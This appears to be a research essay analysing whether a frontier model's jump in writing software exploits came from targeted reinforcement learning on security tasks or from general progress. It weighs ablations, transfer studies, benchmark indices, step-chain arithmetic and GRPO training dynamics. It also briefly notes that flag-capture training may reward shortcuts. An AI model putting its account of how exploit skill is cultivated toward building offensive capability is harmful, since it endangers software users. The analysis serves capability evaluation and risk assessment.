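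The interaction can be much more extreme, with a tiny amount of pretraining data determining whether later RL works. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, gave small models artificial arithmetic problems written as stories, and varied how often one kind of story appeared in pretraining. Half of the later RL problems used that kind of story. When it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the models to handle it. At 1%, RL worked even on the hardest problems.

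### Leaving the tasks out and retraining

The most direct method is an ablation: remove one set of environments, repeat the training and compare the two models. Only the developer can do this with a frontier model, and repeating the post-training takes a lot of computing time. Using a small version of the model would take less, but the result could mislead. In the invented example, an experimenter who had only the weak models would see a difference of 4 points and might conclude that exploit tasks hardly matter.

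An ablation will also understate the effect of security tasks if the remaining tasks, such as software repairs that happen to close security holes, teach the same skill. RL is partly random, so a small difference between one run with the security tasks and one without them may be due to chance.

Sometimes two existing models happen to approximate an ablation. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it pretrained its open-weight model gpt-oss, but not when it pretrained o4-mini, which does about equally well on general tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the two and found similar biology scores. Biology text could still matter, because if a small amount of exposure is enough, as in the arithmetic experiment, half of a large amount will be enough too.

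### What carries over from other kinds of training

Academic researchers usually use RL to train a small model in one domain and then test it in others. If security behaves like those other domains, the results indicate how much security skill a model would have without training on security tasks.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained each copy on 5,000 problems from a single domain. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

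| Training domain | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model's maths score rose by roughly 20 points whatever it was trained on, but its logic and puzzle scores rose by a lot only when it was trained on those tasks. Much of the apparent transfer from maths or logic training to science may just be the model learning to format its answers correctly. The science test, GPQA, offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, presumably because it often failed to give an answer in the required form, and it was still below 25% after training on maths or logic.

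Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in a broader study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models improved readily at maths, coding and science after training in other domains, but improved much less at logic, reading tables and predicting what a program will do unless they were trained on those tasks directly. Both teams suspect that the difference comes from pretraining, because a model pretrained on a lot of maths would already have most of the skill, and almost any RL would bring it out.

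Exploit writing could belong to either group. It is a kind of programming, and there is plenty of public text about it, so it might improve along with coding. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that training in other domains helped models less on difficult tests than on easy ones. Scores rose readily on simple programming exercises but much less on LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests. Exploit writing is closer to the difficult end, so general coding practice is less likely to be enough.

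Transfer can also be uneven or negative. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained on code gained 9.5 points on coding tests and 15.4 on maths, but models trained on maths, code or both showed no average gain on tests that mostly need knowledge. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on maths helped with puzzles but often made coding worse.

Some of these disagreements probably come from the choice of base model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tests one improved where the other got worse. The explanation they offer is that RL mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. In their mathematical model, training leaves a set *S* of favoured strategies and preserves the base model's preferences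 among them. If *M* is the set of strategies that work on a new task, the trained model picks a working one with probability

P(*S* and *M*) / P(*S*),

where P is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy in the set. If no favoured strategy works on the new task, the trained model fails there even if the base model sometimes succeeded.

For exploits, this suggests that coding practice helps to the extent that it rewards habits exploit writing also needs, such as persistence after a failed attempt. It would hurt if it suppressed the approaches that exploits require. The theoretical model's assumptions are too simple to calculate the effect for a frontier system, but it explains why coding practice could improve exploit writing in one developer's model and not in another's.

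Agent tasks, in which models use tools over many steps, are closer to exploit writing than maths problems are. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models in one environment at a time and found average gains of 3.3 to 3.4 points in environments they had not seen, much smaller than the gains in the environments they had trained in. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a single pass through 1,700 coding tasks improved results on all six outside benchmarks. The same group had earlier trained a model on office work with no software engineering tasks, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes what seems to be the same office environment. It included command-line terminals and file systems, so the training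 was closer to programming than "office work" suggests.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) offers a mechanism for such gains, in which RL teaches reusable high-level behaviours that the model combines with specific skills it already had. A model that had learned from its pretraining data how exploits work could use that knowledge once RL on coding tasks had taught it to persist and check its work. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developers, reports that large-scale RL on coding tasks improved the model at other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning.

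Gains of three to six points are far smaller than the jump from 2 to 181 Firefox exploits that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. But most of these experiments used small models and little training, and none measured exploit writing. They show that skill can transfer between domains, but not that general training could produce a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

### Testing on unfamiliar targets

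Researchers can also test a finished model on kinds of software that its security training never included. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes a strict version of this test for agents, with no overlap between training and test environments. If a model had practised only on browser bugs and could exploit nothing else, its skill would clearly come from that practice.

Success on unfamiliar targets would be weaker evidence than failure. A model with strong general skills should succeed, but so should one whose practice on browsers carried over to other software. The test can therefore detect narrow targeted training but can't rule out broad targeted training. It also requires a list of what the model practised on. Outsiders without that list can use private or newly written software, which rules out practice on those exact targets but not on similar ones.

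### Testing before and after a training phase

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing the checkpoints from just before and just after a phase of security training takes much less compute than an ablation and can be done on the frontier model itself. However, a phase usually combines several kinds of task. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes an open security model whose RL phase mixed cybersecurity with maths and instruction following. The model gained 5.8 and 9.7 points on two security benchmarks but 45.1 on HotpotQA, a general test that requires combining facts from several documents. The security gains could have come from the security tasks, from better reasoning, or from following instructions more closely.

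The order of training phases also affects the result. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, then 25.4% after further training on maths. A model trained on maths before science scored 40.8%. A gain measured straight after security training could therefore disappear in later phases, or it could depend on earlier coding practice as well as the security tasks.

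Outsiders sometimes see two checkpoints of a model without knowing what training happened between them. Epoch AI points out that some evaluators tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Late training on security tasks would explain the improvement, but so would more RL of any other kind. Comparing one model's early checkpoint with another's final version can also hide a real difference between the two models.

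### Predicting exploit scores from general ability

Another method requires no access to a model's training. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at each level of the index. One could fit such a curve for an exploit test and compare a model's actual score with the predicted one. A large positive gap, or residual, would suggest that something other than general ability had improved the model's exploit writing. Epoch also found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend over time on a cyber index, which is a different comparison.

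The method depends on how closely benchmark scores follow a single factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the models in the same order. Estimates of how much of the variation in scores one factor can reproduce vary widely. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75%, from 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks. *CogBattery* (2026), which uses tasks modelled on psychological tests for people, gives 39% and needs a second factor.

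Much of the spread probably comes from which tests and models the researchers included. A sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones will show high correlations between almost any two tests, because the new models are better at both. Epoch AI itself warns of this. Krakauer found that the general factor's share on a set of four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Such a drop would make residuals harder to interpret just when they matter most, but the 64% figure rests on only four models, so it is weak evidence.

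A strong general factor would not prove that the skills have a common cause, either. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, every skill needs separate work, and developers do it all because customers want models that can do everything. In that world, targeted training could produce an exploit score exactly in line with the index.

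A large residual can also come from training on tasks other than security. Models score high on Epoch AI's second, weaker factor if they are good at agent tasks but worse at maths and vision, and the highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Exploit writing is a long agent task that involves a lot of code, so a Claude model could do better at it than its general index predicts because Anthropic concentrates on coding agents, even if it gives security no special attention.

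Sharp jumps can also come from the structure of the task. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps that must all work. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 90%, its success rate on the whole exploit rises from 0.1% to 35%. A curve fitted mostly to weaker models could easily miss a rise that steep, and the residual would then reflect a bad forecast.

The choice of statistical method can distort the residual further. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis, a common way of extracting a general factor, treats all variation in scores as shared between tests. Measurement errors in one benchmark, or scores inflated because its answers leaked into training data, then enter the estimate of general ability. Factor models that give each test its own error term avoid this. An index that includes the exploit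 test has a more obvious flaw, because the exploit score is then partly used to predict itself.

### Adding security training to an open model

Researchers who can't remove tasks from a closed model's training can add them to an open model's. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to train gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, then tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. It completed none of the simulated network exercises without hints, before or after the training.

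They attribute the small gain to general weaknesses. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. A little more practice on puzzles did not fix these problems because the model already had extensive general training as an agent.

In the invented example, this experiment corresponds to the step from 1% to 5%. Security tasks added little to a model that still struggled with long tasks in general, as we would expect if the two causes strengthen each other. The result is poor evidence about what the same tasks would add to a frontier model of 2026. The training set was also small and, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, had no examples of real-world zero-days, so a larger and more realistic set might have helped even this model.

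### Checking the training records

An auditor with access to a developer's records could establish which tasks a model was trained on. Some developers disclose part of this themselves. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says that the model's training included RL on reproducing known vulnerabilities in real software, and describes this as a foundation for exploit development. The disclosure is direct evidence of adjacent security training, which would otherwise have to be inferred from benchmark scores.

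Training records are most useful when they are complete and contain no security tasks. The model's actual score is then its score without such tasks, so no ablation is necessary. Opus 5 comes close to this case if Anthropic's account of it is accurate, though it can't show how Mythos Preview would have done without them.

An audit of a model's training would be hard to make complete. An auditor would have to examine the contents of coding tasks as well as their labels, check for loopholes that rewarded the model for getting around restrictions, and trace synthetic data back to the models that produced it.

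### What can distort the comparisons

Many exploit tests use old bugs, and a model may remember published exploits for some of them. A model trained without the security tasks in RL would still remember those exploits, so its success with them would look like general progress even if its coding and reasoning had not improved.

Memorisation can sometimes be detected. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues prepared their training data, they discarded questions on which a weak model gave the official answer more often than a strong one, because they suspected that the answer was wrong and the weak model had memorised it. For exploits, the better safeguard is to test on bugs that became public after the model's training data ends, though the model could still recall general methods.

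Model size is another problem, because it tends to change along with everything else. In *CogBattery*, the main factor correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of parameter count. A larger model may also gain more from the same RL. If a developer's first model with serious security training is also its largest so far, comparing it with its predecessor can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of size. A fair test needs models of the same size, preferably built from the same pretrained base.

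Synthetic data can be an indirect form of targeted training if it includes exploits written by a stronger model. An ablation that removed the environments but kept those examples would then underestimate the effect of targeted training, though it is hard to guess by how much. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss successful solutions from a predecessor of OpenAI's o3 and saw no improvement. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that examples written by a larger Qwen model did much broader damage to Gemma's other skills than to Qwen's, probably because the examples were better suited to a model from the same family.

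A model's score can rise without any gain in skill if the model stops refusing questions or if testers elicit its abilities better. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it declined to answer them. After further training that included rewards for answering, it did better than the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology gains to the end of refusals and to better use of a web browser. The original model never refused on their cyber tests, so refusals did not distort that comparison.

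RL can also make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. To check for this, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after training, and count the problems it solves at least once. Cheng, Huang and colleagues most often found that RL raised success on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, so it had made the model more consistent without widening its range. One exception was BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, where training on maths raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

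The same model can therefore look capable or incapable depending on how many attempts the test allows. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker working on a private copy of some software might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not. Security training that cut the number of attempts from hundreds to one would matter a great deal in practice, even if a tester could have shown, with enough attempts, that the model already had the skill.

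## Did exploit writing jump further than general ability did?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview two months later. Whether the jump in exploit writing between them points to targeted training depends on how much Mythos Preview also improved at other tasks, and on how exploit scores change when a model simply makes fewer mistakes.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

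| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym, through the assigned bug | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitGym, through any bug | 36 | 226 |
| ExploitBench, bugs with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control-flow hijacks | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym, known bugs reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| AISI's 32-step network attack, average steps | 16 | 22 |

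The Firefox and OSS-Fuzz figures come from Carlini and colleagues. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym figures come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Both teams work at Anthropic, though the academics who created ExploitBench checked the transcripts from their benchmark.

The jump was larger on tests that came closer to a complete exploit. On about 7,000 entry points into OSS-Fuzz projects, Mythos Preview caused 595 basic crashes, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity tiers only once, while Mythos Preview hijacked control flow in ten fully patched targets. On ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution in the shared harness, though one other model did so on two bugs with a proprietary scaffold.

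The Firefox figure is the most quoted and probably the most misleading. When Anthropic analysed a formal version of the test for the Mythos Preview card, it found that almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. After Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions, it exploited four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. That is a much less dramatic rise than from 2 exploits to 181. Most of the difference between those totals comes from reliability, which would also matter to an attacker but is different from knowing how to exploit many kinds of flaw.

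Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) whose flaws became known after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next best model. This continued an existing trend, in which simulated takings had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The result is weak evidence against a sudden break, because with only 12 contracts one large theft can change the total a lot.

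### Seven months ahead on security

Raw scores on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on an easy test and ten on a hard one represent different amounts of progress. Epoch AI dealt with this in June 2026 by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one number per model, the Cyber-ECI. It adapted the method behind its general index, whose S-shaped curve for each benchmark depends on the model's ability *C* and on the benchmark's difficulty *D* and steepness *a*:

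expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI explains, for the general index, that a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score on a steep benchmark. It also scaled the CyberGym and ExploitGym scores to allow for tasks that nobody could solve, and found that any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

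The scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month, was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the index alone leaves some doubt about the size of Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5. The article is less cautious and concludes that Mythos Preview is much better at developing exploits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that articles in this series give their authors' views, not necessarily the organisation's.

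Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the smart-contract benchmark and AISI's cyber ranges. ExploitGym and ExploitBench appeared only after Mythos Preview, and most models score close to zero on their hardest parts. It is therefore hard to estimate how steep those two benchmarks are, and so how many months of ordinary progress a jump on them represents. The index also covers more than exploit writing, since it includes capture-the-flag puzzles, attacks on simulated networks and one test of writing rules to detect attackers.

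### How far ahead in general

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's general index, calculated from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, it drew one straight line through its best models up to a chosen release and another through the models after it. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the release chosen.

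That range is wide because few models come after the break. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Opus 4.6. The second calculation bases the later slope on only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so an error in either score changes it greatly. Anthropic warns that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely.

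The distance from the old trend is a steadier measure. Anthropic reported it in the Opus 4.7 card, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead at that rate (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 was one point above the trend, which is within the margin of error.

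Epoch AI's public index gives Mythos Preview a smaller lead. As of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the industry had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Its table has no score for Mythos Preview but has one for Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on its release in June, half a point above the trend. If Mythos Preview had already been that strong in April, it would have been about two and a half months ahead of the trend. This estimate is probably too high, since Mythos 5 is newer and slightly stronger than Mythos Preview.

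| Index | Model | Position against trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, security | Mythos Preview | 7 months ahead (3 to 13) |
| Epoch AI, security | GPT-5.5 | 3 months ahead (1 to 5) |
| Anthropic, general | Mythos Preview | about 5 months ahead |
| Epoch AI, general | Mythos Preview, if equal to Fable 5 | about 2.5 months ahead |
| Epoch AI, general | GPT-5.5 | about 1 month behind |
| Epoch AI, general | GPT-5.5 Pro | about 1 month ahead |

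On these figures, Mythos Preview jumped two to five months further at security than in general. The lower end of the interval for its security lead is three months, about the same as its general lead, so the difference could also be close to zero. The comparison is also rough because Anthropic's line covers only its own models, while Epoch AI's lines cover the whole industry. The public trend was fitted partly to GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, which pulls the line towards them and makes their leads look smaller. Anthropic doesn't publish the full list of tests in its index, so its general figure may include some security gains.

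GPT-5.5 shows a similar gap of two to four months, even though a different company trained it. Both companies may have stepped up security training at about the same time. Exploit tests may also respond more sharply to general progress than most tests do, or Epoch AI's cyber index may exaggerate recent gains. Either of the last two effects would change every strong model's results, so they explain the similar gaps more easily.

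### How long a task the models can finish

AISI tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

For comparison, AISI used results from METR, a research non-profit, to calculate a doubling time for ordinary software tasks. It was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. AISI presents the two fields as advancing at similar rates, which fits the general-progress account. Mythos Preview could still have been unusually good at software, because adding one model has little effect on a trend line that starts in late 2024.

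AISI can't say how far above the security trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are. The longest task in its suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on those six, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth reliably once AISI lifted the token limit. AISI treats the two models together as a departure from the earlier trend, and says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It does not attribute either model's result to a particular kind of training.

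On the simulated company network, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6. The two models were close on this kind of task but much further apart on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 never achieved arbitrary code execution in the shared harness. If Mythos Preview has a special skill, it is in writing exploits.

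Security skill had begun to improve faster well before either model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which used METR's method and tested ten professional security experts. The study found that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Epoch AI's general index sped up similarly, from 6 points a year to 14, once reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Because the two sped up at about the same time, the data suggest that general progress drove much of the earlier improvement in security, but they don't show what happened in April 2026.

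### The argument from uneven gains

Beren Millidge, a researcher who trains language models, argued soon after the announcement that Mythos Preview's uneven gains pointed to targeted training. The model had improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things, and existing models still beat it in some areas. In his experience, a larger model with more pretraining improves broadly but modestly, and a huge spike in one skill usually means the developer has built training tasks for that skill and rewarded success on them. He cites olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, where models improved quickly once developers concentrated on them.

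Millidge calls the argument "highly speculative" and says he has no inside information, but it is a reasonable inference from how recent models have developed. He also applies it to a second spike in the same card, on a test called GraphWalks, where a model must follow links through a very long list of random codes. He suspects that Anthropic trained on similar synthetic tasks to improve the model's use of long documents. That would make the security spike one of several that training choices produced. But if the GraphWalks spike appeared without such training, large isolated spikes can occur on their own, and the security spike is weaker evidence of targeted training.

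The gains are also uneven within security, since the evidence for a jump in finding flaws is much weaker than for a jump in exploiting them. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much effort. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms.

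Broad security training would presumably have made models better at finding vulnerabilities too. A jump only in exploitation would fit training on exploits specifically, which is the kind of training Anthropic denies most plainly. It would also fit general progress if writing an exploit requires getting more steps right in a row than finding a vulnerability does.

### Twelve steps in a row

If an exploit needs 12 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, its chance of completing the exploit is 0.7^12, or about 1.4%. At 95% per step, the chance is about 54%, which is 39 times higher. The same per-step improvement would produce an even larger increase on a longer exploit. Someone who saw only the finished exploits would record a large jump in a skill that the model had seemed to lack.

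| Steps that must all work | At 70% per step | At 95% per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 1.4-fold |
| 3 | 34% | 86% | 2.5-fold |
| 6 | 12% | 74% | 6-fold |
| 12 | 1.4% | 54% | 39-fold |
| 24 | 0.02% | 29% | about 1,500-fold |

AISI's network attack is a chain of 32 known steps. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on it, the model completed an average of 22 steps, about 40% more than Opus 4.6's 16. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 out of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.6 never did. The same runs can look like steady progress or a new ability, depending on whether we count steps or complete attacks.

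ExploitGym results can also be used to estimate how much models improved at each step of writing an exploit. If 65% of the benchmark's bugs are exploitable, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 2.6% of those and Mythos Preview on 27%. If each exploit takes a chain of 12 equally difficult steps, the success rate per step rose from 74% to 90%, so the error rate fell from 26% to 10%. The number 12 is a guess, but for any length from 3 to 24 steps, the error rate per step falls by a factor of between 2 and 2.7. Over the same two months, the failure rate on CyberGym, where the task depends much less on a chain of steps, also halved, from 33% to 17% with Mythos Preview. A tenfold rise in exploits can therefore come from an improvement about as large as the one on an easier test.

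The calculation leaves out retries, which matter a lot in practice. An exploit writer can try again when a step fails. If a model gets a step right 70% of the time, notices its failures and always makes one more attempt, it will succeed on 91% of steps. That raises its success on 12-step exploits from 1.4% to 32%, even though no single attempt is more likely to work. Anthropic names autonomy as one of the general improvements behind Mythos Preview's exploits, and retrying is one way autonomy could have had such a large effect.

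The weakness of the chain argument is that it assumes every step is about equally hard. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on each of eleven steps and 2.5% of the time on the twelfth would complete the same 1.4% of its exploits, and raising its success on that last step to 95% would bring it to the same 54%. But this model would have gained only one specific skill, which a set of targeted exercises might teach.

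ExploitBench records intermediate progress, and its results look partly like this second case. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues found that every model could reach or trigger the bugs, and that models from Opus 4.6 onwards could build some primitives inside V8's sandbox. They describe a "capability cliff" at the sandbox's edge. Without reminders, GPT-5.5 got past it on only two of the 41 bugs, whereas Mythos Preview did so on more than half, and on almost half it went on to control what the program executed. So a large part of the jump happened at one barrier, which fits Millidge's account better than an even improvement would. But getting past that barrier takes many steps, and the benchmark doesn't score them separately, so there may be another chain within it.

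### Size, late training and full marks

Mythos Preview may also have been unusually large. The commentator thezvi thinks its extra size explains why it was above Anthropic's general trend, since Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and fell almost exactly on the trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions a leak that places the model in a new tier above Opus. It also quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic trained the model with about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, which would be roughly in line with the long-run growth of training compute across the industry. Anthropic has confirmed none of this. Millidge also thinks the model is very large, but he considers size a poor explanation for a gain so concentrated in security.

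Model size can't explain the whole lead on security. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, which would put it about three months ahead of trend, while the April version was seven months ahead. Two checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters, so about four months of the lead seem to have come from later training. This estimate is rough because the two checkpoints did not take all the same tests, but it suggests that the content of Anthropic's late training matters more than the size of the model.

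Tests that have become too easy can hide gains in both exploit writing and general ability. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench puzzles in Anthropic's subset on every attempt and was already close to the maximum score on CyberGym, so these tests hide part of its lead on security. Anthropic also found that most of the benchmarks in its general index were too easy for the model. A model that goes from 88% to 94% on a general test has halved its errors but gained only six points, while a rise from 2% to 27% on a new exploit test looks much larger. Part of the uneven pattern that Millidge observed could come from comparing old tests that leave little room for improvement with new ones that leave plenty.

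The spike is still some evidence for targeted training, because such training would make a spike more likely. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance of serious security training, and that a spike like Mythos Preview's would appear in 70% of cases with such training and 40% without it. The spike should then raise their estimate to 64%. These percentages are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 40% figure. Someone who thinks general progress rarely produces a spike might use 10% instead, and would end up 88% confident. The chain calculation is a reason to use a figure well above 10%. If Anthropic's statements have already convinced someone that targeted training was unlikely, the spike should not change their estimate much.

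### GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI calculated its cyber index before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out, so the index has no figure in months for either model. Astra's scores on individual tests suggest another large gain in security skill. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real, current software and devices, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. On Irregular's simulated operations, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

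Astra scored only slightly higher than Sol on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (61.2 compared with 60.9), according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Three Claude models scored higher than both. Taken alone, these figures show a sharper contrast between security and general ability than anything in the Mythos Preview results. But they come from a single index, and a different set of tests might show a much larger general gain for Astra.

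Irregular's shorter tasks produced a result that the chain argument does not explain well. Astra's success rate rose from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion (avoiding detection). Both models had plenty of room to improve at evasion, and a general gain in care and persistence should have helped. However, the whole suite has only 22 challenges, so a few unusual evasion tasks could explain this result.

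Scores on exploit benchmarks can also depend heavily on which bugs the test contains. noze reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer bugs may be harder, and Astra may also have known more about the old ones from public write-ups or practice on similar flaws. If it did, part of the rise on the original benchmark comes from familiarity with V8 and its history, which a model can gain from either general reading or targeted training.

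## What does deliberate training on security tasks add?

Since 2025, developers and academic researchers have published several experiments in which they added security tasks to a model's training, mostly with open models. Most of these groups trained models to solve puzzles or reproduce known bugs, so the results are better evidence about the effects of training on related security tasks than about the effects of training on writing exploits.

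### Why exploit writing suits reinforcement learning

Millidge suspects that most of Mythos Preview's improvement at security came from RL on attack and defence tasks, and that it was probably the first model to be seriously trained on them. He says he is speculating without inside knowledge, but his reasons for expecting such training to work well are about the task itself, so they don't depend on what Anthropic did.

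One reason is that a scorer can check within moments an attack that took hours to devise. Practice targets are also plentiful, since anyone can download a huge variety of software. Developers could also adapt the simulated workplaces and tools they had already built for training models to code. Millidge suspects that Anthropic found this especially easy because it could convert the security tests it already ran on its models before release. There is no public evidence that it did so.

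A security training task usually needs a flaw that someone has already confirmed, so there are fewer targets than the amount of free software suggests. Xiaomi chose to train *MiMo-V2.6* on reproducing bugs partly because OSS-Fuzz offers tens of thousands of confirmed ones, more than it could find for any other security task. Exploit tasks are scarcer, since many confirmed bugs can't be used to take control of the machine. A model that practised on an unexploitable bug would never earn the reward, however good its attempts were.

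Easy checking also has a drawback. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that when researchers select training examples by whether the model captured the flag, nobody examines how it did so. Such training may therefore reward shortcuts and teach less exploit writing than the rise in scores suggests.

### Why coding skill has to come first

RL can't get started unless the model already succeeds occasionally. Millidge thinks Mythos Preview's skill at ordinary software engineering let it succeed often enough for RL to start. The need for occasional success follows from the arithmetic of a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO has the model make several attempts at each task (Xiaomi used 16). In its basic form, it gives each attempt an "advantage"

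*A* = *R* − (average *R* of the group),

where *R* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The same happens if all 16 succeed. When a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the share of groups that teach the model something is

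1 − (1 − *p*)^16 − *p*^16.

This share is 1.6% when *p* is 0.1%, 15% when *p* is 1%, and 56% when *p* is 5%. General progress that raised a model's success rate from 0.1% to 5% would therefore make the same exploit tasks about 35 times as useful for training. A developer could have a good set of exploit tasks for a long time, gain almost nothing from it, and then see a sharp jump once the model got better at coding. That jump would require both the exploit tasks and the general progress.

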